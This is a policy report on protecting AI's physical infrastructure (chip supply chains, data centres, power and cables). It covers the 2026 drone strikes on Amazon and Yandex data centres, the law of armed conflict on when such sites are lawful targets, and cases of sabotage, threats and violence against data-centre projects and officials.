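# Protecting the Physical Infrastructure of AI from Sabotage and Market Manipulation

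## What AI runs on and why it needs defending

The physical infrastructure of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of specialised computer chips, the data centres that house them, and the power lines and communications cables that serve the centres. AI companies use this infrastructure to build models from data, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the processing capacity of the chips, which analysts usually count in chips or chip-hours.

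Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, which a thief can copy without the owner noticing. The equipment is expensive and fixed in place, and the threats to it are older. A hostile state can bomb it in open war or damage it by sabotage, meaning deliberate disruption short of military attack. It can also withhold parts the owners need or manipulate the prices they pay. In 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf and Ukrainian drones struck data centres in Russia. Several American policy institutes now want governments to treat such sites as assets to defend.

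### From the chip factory to the seabed

The AI supply chain starts in chip factories. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, but other companies manufacture them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on three makers of specialised memory and on one Dutch firm, ASML, for its most complex machines. Analysts call a stage like this a chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that buyers can't continue production if they lose one. A new leading-edge factory takes several years to build and bring up to full output, and few other firms have the know-how to run one.

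Manufacturers mount the finished chips in servers and stack the servers in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's standard rack for its Blackwell chips holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws around 10 kilowatts. Racks are the easiest part of the chain to replace, if the owner can buy a new one. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so the wait depends on the buyer's place in the queue and, for some buyers, on export rules. Yandex, the Russian internet company, ran its three supercomputers on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

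The data centre supplies the racks with steady power and removes their heat. Air cannot remove heat at that density, so coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then release it to the atmosphere. Diesel generators cover short failures of the main supply, providing redundancy, or spare capacity that takes over when a part fails. The plans for one of the data centres that serve the AI developer Anthropic include 238 such generators. American air-pollution rules effectively limit them to brief use.

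Building a large data center campus takes around two years. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, at $32 billion including the computers, and its construction workforce at a few thousand. Construction can be faster. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. The two-year figure also assumes starting from empty land, so a damaged site that kept its power connection and some of its buildings might return to service sooner.

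Electricity arrives through high-voltage lines, substations and large transformers, which lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Some campuses begin with their own gas turbines and join the grid later, as Abilene planned to do. The grid is the part that owners can do least to speed up. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that permitting and building a new high-voltage line in the United States takes about a decade. It also warns that losing specialised grid equipment could keep a facility offline for months, far longer than most sites' backup power would last.

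Fibre-optic cables carry users' requests to data centres and the answers back, and they connect data centres to one another. Cables between continents run along the seabed. A data centre that has full power but no outside link can keep computing, but it cannot serve anyone. Crews can usually repair a cut cable on land within days. A break at sea needs a specialised ship and more often takes weeks, which is still quick compared with the time needed for a power line or a chip factory.

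### Size and concentration

Companies seldom publish how many chips a data center holds, so electrical power is the usual measure of size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates it from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In November 2026 the largest site was New Carlisle, an Amazon campus that serves Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts available to its computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed with 946 megawatts and Stargate Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, though a data center does not always draw its full capacity. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch has ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, which also depends on how modern the chips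 are.

AI data centers are getting larger. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and New Carlisle about 1,925. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Any one campus is still a small share of the world total, though. AI data centres had a combined power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, of which New Carlisle accounts for a few per cent at most. Losing it would hurt the company that had planned its next model around it, but would not stop AI worldwide.

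Ownership of AI compute is concentrated among hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and, in most cases, rent out the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from these and other cloud firms, so the developer that would suffer most from an attack is often not the company that decides how the data centre is protected. Of all the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

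The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, new production would soon add more capacity worldwide than any one attack removed. The victim could still struggle to replace what it lost, because most of the new chips already have buyers waiting.

### Training sites and cloud sites

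The term "data centre" covers two kinds of site. A general cloud site hosts email, payment systems, maps and business software for thousands of customers, while a purpose-built AI site trains models, runs them for users, or does both. The AI sites are far larger. *Data Centers* (Livio, Gattie and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 10 megawatts as typical for a traditional facility and more than 100 for an AI one.

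Cloud services and training runs also fail differently. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that a fault in one zone does not stop the others. A customer who pays for copies in two zones can keep running if one fails. A training run has no such backup by default. It links thousands of chips into one machine, and losing even a little data between them can stall the whole run. Developers save copies of the half-trained model as they go, so an interruption usually loses them time and chip-hours but not the work already done, provided the copies are stored elsewhere.

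Cloud operators like to build data centers near their customers because many services need a quick reply, but distance adds little to a chatbot's response time. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. AI companies therefore build where power is plentiful, which in the United States has meant Texas and the Midwest, often far from the cities they serve.

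An attack on a site that serves users affects the public sooner than an attack on one that only trains models. When Ukrainian drones hit Yandex, a cloud provider Russians use every day, people had trouble sending email and making payments. The loss of a site used only for training would delay a future model, and the public might notice nothing for months. But the distinction is becoming less clear. Two of the Yandex sites did both training and serving, and an AI campus can do both at the same time. Governments are also coming to rely on inference as they do on ordinary cloud services. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI in the United States whose outputs are the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security.

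### Why an advantage is also a target

Governments value compute partly because it is physical. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) observes that algorithms and know-how spread easily, whereas compute has a narrow, specialised supply chain that policy can control. The United States has used this control against China by restricting exports of advanced chips. Because the supply chain depends on a few firms and shipments, adversaries can also look for the few places where damage or a supply cut would slow the United States.

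Owners cannot hide the largest sites, because the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where it is visible to commercial satellites. Some commercial data centres also run military systems. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), points out that the Pentagon's shared cloud and its battlefield command network use the same commercial power and servers as industry, which gives an enemy a military reason to strike a building that mostly handles civilian work. The American Security Project calls data centres both strategic assets and "increasingly lucrative targets". *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, predicts that the new giant campuses will become high-value targets in future wars.

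In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Egan sees the deal as a way to draw the UAE closer to Washington, but Iran has since threatened the campus by name, and the Emirati government is reportedly reviewing the plan.

### The argument for defending it

The case for public action rests on four premises:

1. Advantage in AI depends on compute.
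2. Compute depends on a small number of assets that stay in one place and take a long time to replace.
3. A rival can reduce someone else's compute, either by damaging those assets or by controlling their price, supply or ownership.
4. The owners, left to themselves, protect these assets less than society needs.

If all four hold, governments have reason to step in with rules, money or armed force. The organisations that make this case rely on different parts of it.

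Egan gives the fullest defence of the link between compute and advantage, including against an apparent counterexample. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched one OpenAI had released a little over four months earlier, and it used far less compute than comparable Western models. Egan answers that this fits a known trend, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. A follower two years behind therefore needs only an eighth of the compute the leader used. Advancing the frontier still takes more compute each time, as does serving a model to millions of people. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

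The Council on Foreign Relations published Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* in October 2026, days after the Yandex strikes. It focuses on the vulnerability of the sites, arguing that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build. Its examples are all of physical damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation also counts states that restrict supply as a threat, citing China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

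Such restrictions are sometimes called market manipulation. In law, that term means deliberately creating a false price, for instance by trading in a way that misleads other buyers and sellers. In policy debates, it also covers a state or company using its control of supply, price or ownership to weaken a rival, which may be legal and may not involve a false price.

The sources suggest that data centre owners have too little incentive to spend on security and lack the means to stop some attacks. A company weighs its own losses when it sets its security budget, and leaves out most of the losses an outage would cause everyone else. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), grants that technology companies have capable security teams but notes that they have no armies, air defences or national intelligence services. *Data Is Physical;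 Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026), also from CSIS, urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings as data centres spread. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that no single company can defend against threats that cross corporate lines. American Security Project adds that no federal agency is in charge when someone attacks a data centre, because the United States has not listed data centres as a critical infrastructure sector of their own, a status that brings government duties and support. Regulation or subsidies might fix the weak incentives, but neither would enable a cloud company to defend itself against missiles.

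## How military strikes have disabled data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Seven months later, Ukraine struck three Yandex sites in Russia within four days. Both companies had spare capacity in other buildings, but the attackers hit more buildings than that capacity could cover, and some customers permanently lost their data.

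### The Gulf, March 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, several of which host American bases. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, the two direct hits on data centres in the UAE caused fires and power cuts, and the firefighting did further damage. It was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the Bahrain data centre and narrowly missed or had aimed at something else nearby.

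Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, first told customers that "objects" had struck one UAE data centre and started a fire, without saying what they were, 404 Media reported. About 60 AWS services were down at the time. By 3 March, AWS had confirmed that drones were responsible at all three sites and warned that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

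The AWS region in the UAE is designed to survive the loss of one of its three availability zones, but the strikes badly impaired two at once. The third kept running, though some services there were also disrupted because they depended on the damaged zones, according to an AWS notice in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. Bahrain initially lost only one zone, and the design worked better there. On 2 March that zone still had no power, but some services had begun to recover by shifting their traffic elsewhere, according to AWS updates on the outage tracker IsDown (2026).

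Much of the harm came after the impact. AWS listed structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers, with more affected, and that flooding and failed cooling worsened the damage. Fourteen racks is a small loss for a large data centre, so the secondary damage probably explains much of the outage.

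The strikes disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and customers in the UAE could not use some food-delivery apps. Eleven days later the UAE data centres were still not working normally.

In April a second Bahrain zone failed and took the whole region offline (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). At the end of that month neither region could support customers' applications, and AWS had stopped billing for them. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in early March.

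AWS also conceded that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A Bahrain customer who had followed the usual advice and kept copies in two zones could therefore have lost both. AWS said that most customers in the two regions had already moved by then, using backups or data they could still reach. It promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, almost a year after the first strike.

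### Iran's list of targets

The strikes on Amazon began a longer campaign of threats. On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), an article by four lawyers who advise technology companies. A week later Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, published a list of about 30 sites in the Middle East that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". The sites belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and some were ordinary offices (Euronews, *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, 2026).

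On 31 March the Guards themselves named 18 companies, in a statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). They accused American technology and AI firms of helping to select and track people for assassination, and said they would treat these firms as legitimate targets from then on. The list extended beyond cloud providers to Apple, Tesla and Intel. According to the trade publication Capacity (2026), the only company on it from outside the United States appeared to be G42, an AI firm from the UAE.

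Three days later a Guards general released a video with satellite images of Stargate, the AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi. He said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination works. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Iran's security chief warned again in October that data centres and the cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed. By then Iran was threatening data centres to deter attacks on other targets.

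### Russia and Ukraine, October 2026

Russia struck Ukrainian data centres before Ukraine struck Russian ones. It was still striking them in late September and calling the attacks a "mandatory digital detox", according to *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Kyiv described its attacks on Yandex as retaliation. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places them in a wider Ukrainian effort to hurt Russia's economy by hitting the infrastructure of its largest businesses.

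Ukrainian drones hit the Yandex data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, on 8 October. They hit the one at Kaluga, to the south-west, on 9 October and one near Vladimir, to the east, on 11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir centres shut down completely, while the Kaluga centre lost several modules, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

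The disruption affected Yandex's search engine, taxi service, food delivery, payments, email and voice assistant, Alice, as well as outside companies that rent its servers, including banks, supermarkets and news sites. Taxi drivers could not withdraw their earnings. The Insider found disruption in at least six countries. Two Russian government systems, which track veterinary controls and pesticides, went into emergency mode. The agency in charge of them blamed a power cut in the Vladimir region, so the drones may have caused that failure only indirectly.

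Yandex had regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five, according to BBC News Russian, as cited by Meduza. In October it lost two sites outright and part of Kaluga, its largest. The displaced load was probably more than twice what Yandex had practised with, and fewer intact sites remained to take it. After the third strike, the cloud platform went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that Yandex had "run out of spare capacity".

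A drill is also easier to reverse than an attack. When engineers shut down an undamaged data centre, its disks stay readable and they can switch it back on if the other sites have problems. After a strike, they cannot count on either. Yandex referred customers to three competitors for backup capacity, but this helped only those who could still access their data or already had a copy.

Yandex's search, maps, taxi and email services and its Alice assistant began to return within days, some with limited functions, but its cloud platform was still in emergency mode on 12 October. By 10 November Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud, and it said the other 2.84% could not be recovered. Replacing hardware will take longest. The newspaper Kommersant reported that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months, and that buying a significant volume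 before the end of 2026 would be nearly impossible. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year on 29 October.

Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates from the cloud unit's 2025 results that the 2.84% could amount to about 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) notes that Yandex did not disclose the volume, the number of customers affected or how it calculated the percentage. Yandex said that only customers with no backup on the platform lost data. It has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines, the rented computers that most cloud customers use.

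In the week after the Vladimir strike on Yandex, Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

### What happened to Yandex's AI supercomputers

The struck sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models and run its services. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was near Vladimir. Chervonenkis ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in 2021. Accounts conflict on what happened to the three machines.

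In an article that Meduza (2026) republished on 15 October, four computing specialists told the science outlet T-invariant that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. They reasoned that smoke from a fire could reach machines the flames never touched, because the Yandex sites cool their servers with filtered outside air. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board, and combustion products corrode metal. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex had begun adding liquid cooling in the summer, which the specialists thought would offer better protection, but they doubted that it had finished.

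On 26 October Yandex said the strikes had not damaged any of its three supercomputers. It had removed them and was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). This was the company's first comment on the machines since the attacks began, The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported. The comment referred to what would happen "once" they were back online, so they were still out of service more than two weeks after the first strike.

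Neither account is strong. The specialists argued from the design of the buildings and the likely effects of fire. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it had customers and investors to reassure, and it said nothing for 18 days. The two accounts may overlap, since Yandex could describe a machine that only needs cleaning as undamaged. Moving the supercomputers suggests that Yandex thinks they are worth saving, but it would presumably also move damaged ones for repair.

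Later coverage has not settled whether the supercomputers were damaged. The page title of *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article of 14 November, calls them damaged. This contradicts Yandex, but a page title is weak evidence, and no independent inspection appears to be public. Better evidence would be Yandex showing the machines working again or releasing its next large model on time.

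### Cloud services and AI training

When a cloud region loses several zones, copies of data inside it may be lost together, leaving customers dependent on what they have stored elsewhere. In both cases, customers with usable backups could recover, while those without them suffered the permanent losses. Customers also needed computers to run on, and even Yandex customers with perfect copies of their data had to find servers while the other victims were looking for them too.

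The evidence on AI training is much weaker. The Amazon sites were general cloud data centres, and the known effects of the strikes on them were on banks, apps and business software. The Yandex supercomputers did train AI models. If Yandex's account is right, the company lost some weeks of computing, but if the specialists are right, it could take months or years to regain the same capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations, writing before Yandex's statement, expected the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already far behind.

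The strikes also affected training and serving differently. Alice started to come back within days, but the supercomputers were still offline on 26 October. Yandex could apparently restore at least part of an AI service without the supercomputers it uses for training.

Yandex's response to the threat, moving its machines, would be hard to copy at a modern AI campus. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three supercomputers are independent of one another and can be housed in different places. The chips in a large American campus work as one machine, and few other places have enough power and cooling for all of them, so an owner who saved the chips after an attack might have nowhere to run them.

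Neither case shows what would happen if an attacker hit such a campus during a training run. Saved copies of the model would limit the loss of work, but the developer would need a comparable cluster to continue training. Yandex had difficulty replacing far less equipment, which suggests a long wait.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict sets out what each side may attack once a war has begun. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so the lawfulness of the strikes on Amazon does not depend on who started the war with Iran. The law classes every building as either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective, which a party to the war may attack if it also obeys the rules on limiting civilian harm.

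A building is a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but states generally accept this definition as binding on everyone. Whether a data centre makes an effective contribution to military action depends on its use, meaning what it does now, and its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. According to the March analysis in Just Security, a data centre makes such a contribution if it processes military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not if it only stores personnel records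 for civilian officials such as park rangers.

A contract between a data centre's owner and an army does not show that a particular building is used for military work. Amazon is one of four companies that supply the Pentagon's shared cloud, and the American military reportedly kept using Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs largely on Amazon's cloud, during the campaign against Iran. None of this shows that military work was running in the particular buildings that Iran hit.

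*When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 analysis from Just Security, explains that under this test a data centre does not become a lawful target merely because someone once trained a military model there. It must be contributing to military action now, or the enemy must plan to use it that way. An attacker needs reliable evidence of such a plan, and the mere possibility of converting a building to military use is not enough. A site that is training or updating a military system could therefore be a lawful target until the work is finished, and then become a civilian object again. A commercial training campus would remain civilian even if armies might one day find its models useful.

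#### Iran's reasons

Iran gave two justifications for the Amazon strikes. State television said the Guards had attacked in order "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. An attack for that purpose cannot be lawful, because an attacker must establish that a building is a military objective before striking it. Iran also argued, according to Hickey and colleagues, that the American military had used the data centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If that was true, the buildings would probably have qualified as military objectives.

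No public evidence shows that this claim was true. The Intercept (2026) reported that nobody outside knew whether the buildings had served military purposes, and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warned against treating the strikes as lawful merely because a data centre can become a target. According to Just Security, the United States probably did not keep sensitive military data there, because its rules generally require cloud contractors to store government data in the United States or on military premises. Military use for AI processing is more plausible, since an army may want computers near the fighting to get quick responses. Other states in the war might also have used the sites. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a building is civilian must presume that it is.

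The later threats have less legal support. The test applies to individual buildings, so a list of 18 companies does not make their property targetable, and neither does calling a whole industry part of the enemy's war effort. Iran would have to show what each office or data centre was doing. It also could not justify hitting the UAE as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to force an enemy back within the law. According to the July analysis, even where the law still permits reprisals, they may be directed only at the state that broke the rules. Iran complained of conduct by the United States and Israel.

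#### Mixed use and civilian harm

Cloud companies often host military and civilian customers on the same servers and separate them with software. Hickey and colleagues warn that this sharing makes it easier for an enemy to argue that the hardware itself contributes to military action. The majority view is that a whole building becomes a military objective once part of it serves the military. A minority view holds that the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify and precisely hit only the military part, which will seldom be possible with drones and fire.

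Even then the attack must be proportionate. The expected harm to civilians and their property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. States disagree about what to count:

- The United States and Israel treat a building like this as a single military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside it does not weigh against the attack.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross counts the civilian servers. It would also require the attacker to consider a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against the military's systems alone.

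If the military keeps copies of its data at other sites, destroying one building gains the attacker less, so the Red Cross approach would permit less civilian damage.

Both approaches leave out much of what people in Dubai and Moscow experienced. The law counts death, injury and physical damage, including indirect harm that the attacker could foresee, such as patients suffering because a hospital's systems failed. It does not count inconvenience, so trouble with banking would matter only if it led to something physical, such as severe hunger. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it is not, the permanent loss of a company's records may not count. An attacker may also know little about which services a data centre hosts, because operators keep that information private for security reasons.

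Ukraine's description of its strikes on Yandex as retaliation gives them no legal basis, because both Russia and Ukraine have joined Additional Protocol I, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Yandex's importance to the Russian economy does not provide a legal basis either. The United States argues that a military may attack property whose income sustains the enemy's war effort, but most states and scholars reject that view as too broad.

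Ukraine would need evidence that each of the three data centres was serving the Russian military. In July, after Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight workers, President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones. That would make them lawful targets if the intelligence was sound, and the same reasoning could apply to a data centre that ran Russian military software.

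#### Keeping military work apart

The law also requires governments to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attack, which can mean keeping military computing away from civilian services. South Korea built a separate data centre for defence, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that can run apart from the company's public cloud. Where separation is impossible, a military could at least avoid sites that host systems for hospitals and banks.

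SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centres should not count as lawful targets at all. It also asks governments and operators to take precautions that keep data centres from becoming targets. The exemption is a proposal for how states should read the law, and the current test for lawful targets does not include it. Israel has argued that large technology companies offer its forces capabilities that government data centres cannot match.

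Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell possible attackers what civilian services their sites support, since an attacker must weigh the harm of disrupting them. They also recommend separating military from civilian work, but doubt that many companies can do it yet. When an army buys the same commercial service as civilians, the company may only be able to tell military from civilian use by looking at who is logged in.

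## Sabotage by intruders, insiders and small groups

Outside a war, the people who might attack AI infrastructure are agents of a hostile state, workers at the site, extremists, and local opponents of a project who turn violent. In 2025 and 2026, attackers shot at a councillor's home, threw a firebomb at an AI executive's home, set fire to a building site and, prosecutors say, bombed a power substation. No intruder or employee shut down a working data centre in any of the well-documented cases.

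### Who has access and what they want

Hostile-state agents have the most money and training, but they normally have no right to enter a site. They would have to break in, pose as workers or recruit someone who already has a pass. They might want to steal model weights, slow a rival's AI programme or prepare damage for a later crisis. The American Security Project considers rival states the most likely and most capable of the intruders who have entered data centres, though it expects most physical attacks inside the United States to come from Americans. It adds that operators rarely report intrusions because they are not required to. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that states have not tried.

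Hacking is the clearest sign that states are preparing for sabotage. In February 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, reported that China had kept access to energy, water, transport and communications networks in the United States for at least five years, with the aim of disrupting them in a conflict over Taiwan. Evidence of physical sabotage by states is weaker. On 23 September 2026 someone set fire to a station in Poland that serves the Starlink satellite network, and Turkish police later arrested 85 people, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. The arrests do not show that a state ordered the fire, and the target was a satellite station rather than a data centre.

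Insiders such as staff, maintenance contractors and construction crews already have passes, and some of them know which failures would be hardest to repair. They may act for money, out of a grievance or for a foreign government. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Cloud services that host federal systems must meet federal security standards, but elsewhere the owner or customer mostly decides whom to vet. Vetting is a large task on a campus with several thousand builders from many subcontractors.

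Insider sabotage is plausible but hard to document. American Security Project says insider breaches are five times as frequent as external ones, but it cites an IBM report on data breaches, which is poor evidence about physical damage. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also lists employees as a risk. Neither organisation describes a case in which a worker sabotaged an AI data centre. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such cases quiet, so some may never have become public.

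Extremists seldom have inside access, so they attack what they can reach. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies two aims. Some extremists attack well-known people to inspire imitators, while others attack infrastructure to stop the technological system from working. Anarchists have carried out many of the European attacks, but far-right "eco-fascists" and people with no clear ideology have also attacked technology. According to Lubrano, lone actors and small cells choose similar targets with only limited coordination.

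Local opponents usually want to stop one project. Few could get near a hyperscaler's executives, but they know which council members voted for the rezoning and often where those members live.

### Attacks and threats against people

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson was at home but unhurt. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) reports that police called the shooting isolated. The shooter was still unidentified a month later, according to *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), a review by ACLED, a group that tracks political violence. The note makes the motive fairly clear, but nobody can yet say whether the shooter was a neighbour, an activist or someone else.

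Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors allege that the suspect, a 20-year-old from Texas, had travelled there to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to a related business. He reportedly carried a manifesto about the danger AI poses to human existence, so his complaint was apparently with AI itself rather than with data centres, the subject of the Indianapolis note.

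Threats are more common than attacks. In December 2025 a county councillor in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon has its largest AI campus, said that while she was at a meeting about data centres, someone had "swatted" her family by making a false emergency call to send armed police to their home. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* reports that the next month police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident over threats to shoot city officials or contractors.

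Threats can also drive officials out of their jobs. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May 2026 after death threats over a 1.4-gigawatt Stargate project, according to the Miami Herald. The township board had originally voted against rezoning the land, but construction went ahead after a settlement.

### Fires and damage at building sites

The clearest example of an attack on an AI building project is from November 2025, when an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at the Equinix data centre in Meudon, near Paris. The cell accused Equinix of helping with mass surveillance and with weapons for the war in Gaza. Lubrano does not give figures for the damage or the delay.

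Flashpoint's *Data Center Physical Security* (2026) reports that activists in the Netherlands threw balloons of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam on 19 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that Dutch police arrested hundreds of people after a violent protest at a Microsoft data centre, and seized break-in tools and items they suspected had come from the construction site. The two accounts may describe the same protest, and most of the people arrested may have damaged nothing.

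A data centre is probably easier to enter during construction than after it is finished, because crews and deliveries come and go all day and the permanent barriers may not be in place yet. An attack at that stage would delay the project and cost the owner money, but it would not interrupt service to users. The loss grows sharply once the chips have arrived.

### Plots and attacks against working sites

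The best-documented plot against a working data centre dates from 2021, when Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old from Wichita Falls, Texas, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. He believed that the FBI and the CIA used its servers, and he wanted to anger what he called the oligarchy, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data center targeted in Texas man's foiled bomb plot, FBI says*.

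A member of the public reported Pendley, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers*. An undercover FBI employee then posed as a supplier and gave him fake explosives. Agents arrested him once he had put them in his car (Washingtonian, 2021). He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case shows that at least one person was willing to attack a data centre, but not that he could have obtained working explosives or got past Amazon's security. The tip-off led to his arrest before fences or guards had to stop him.

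The closest recent case is in Mesa, Arizona, where an explosion and fire early on 21 June 2026 damaged a substation that supplies an Apple data centre. Prosecutors say a 23-year-old man cut through the fence and tried to place a homemade bomb, which went off and burned him badly. He called the emergency services himself. *Mesa Man Indicted on Arson and Weapons Charges in SRP Substation Bombing* (Focal News, 2026) puts the damage at almost $148,000 and reports no outage at the data centre. The man has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027.

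Prosecutors have not publicly given a motive, so it is too early to call this an attack on AI. The man may have chosen the substation because of the data centre, the electricity company or some private reason. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reports that he did not work for the utility, so the case is not evidence of an insider threat either. Arsonists who cut power to 45,000 homes in Berlin in January 2026 did name AI's electricity use among their reasons, but their target was the grid.

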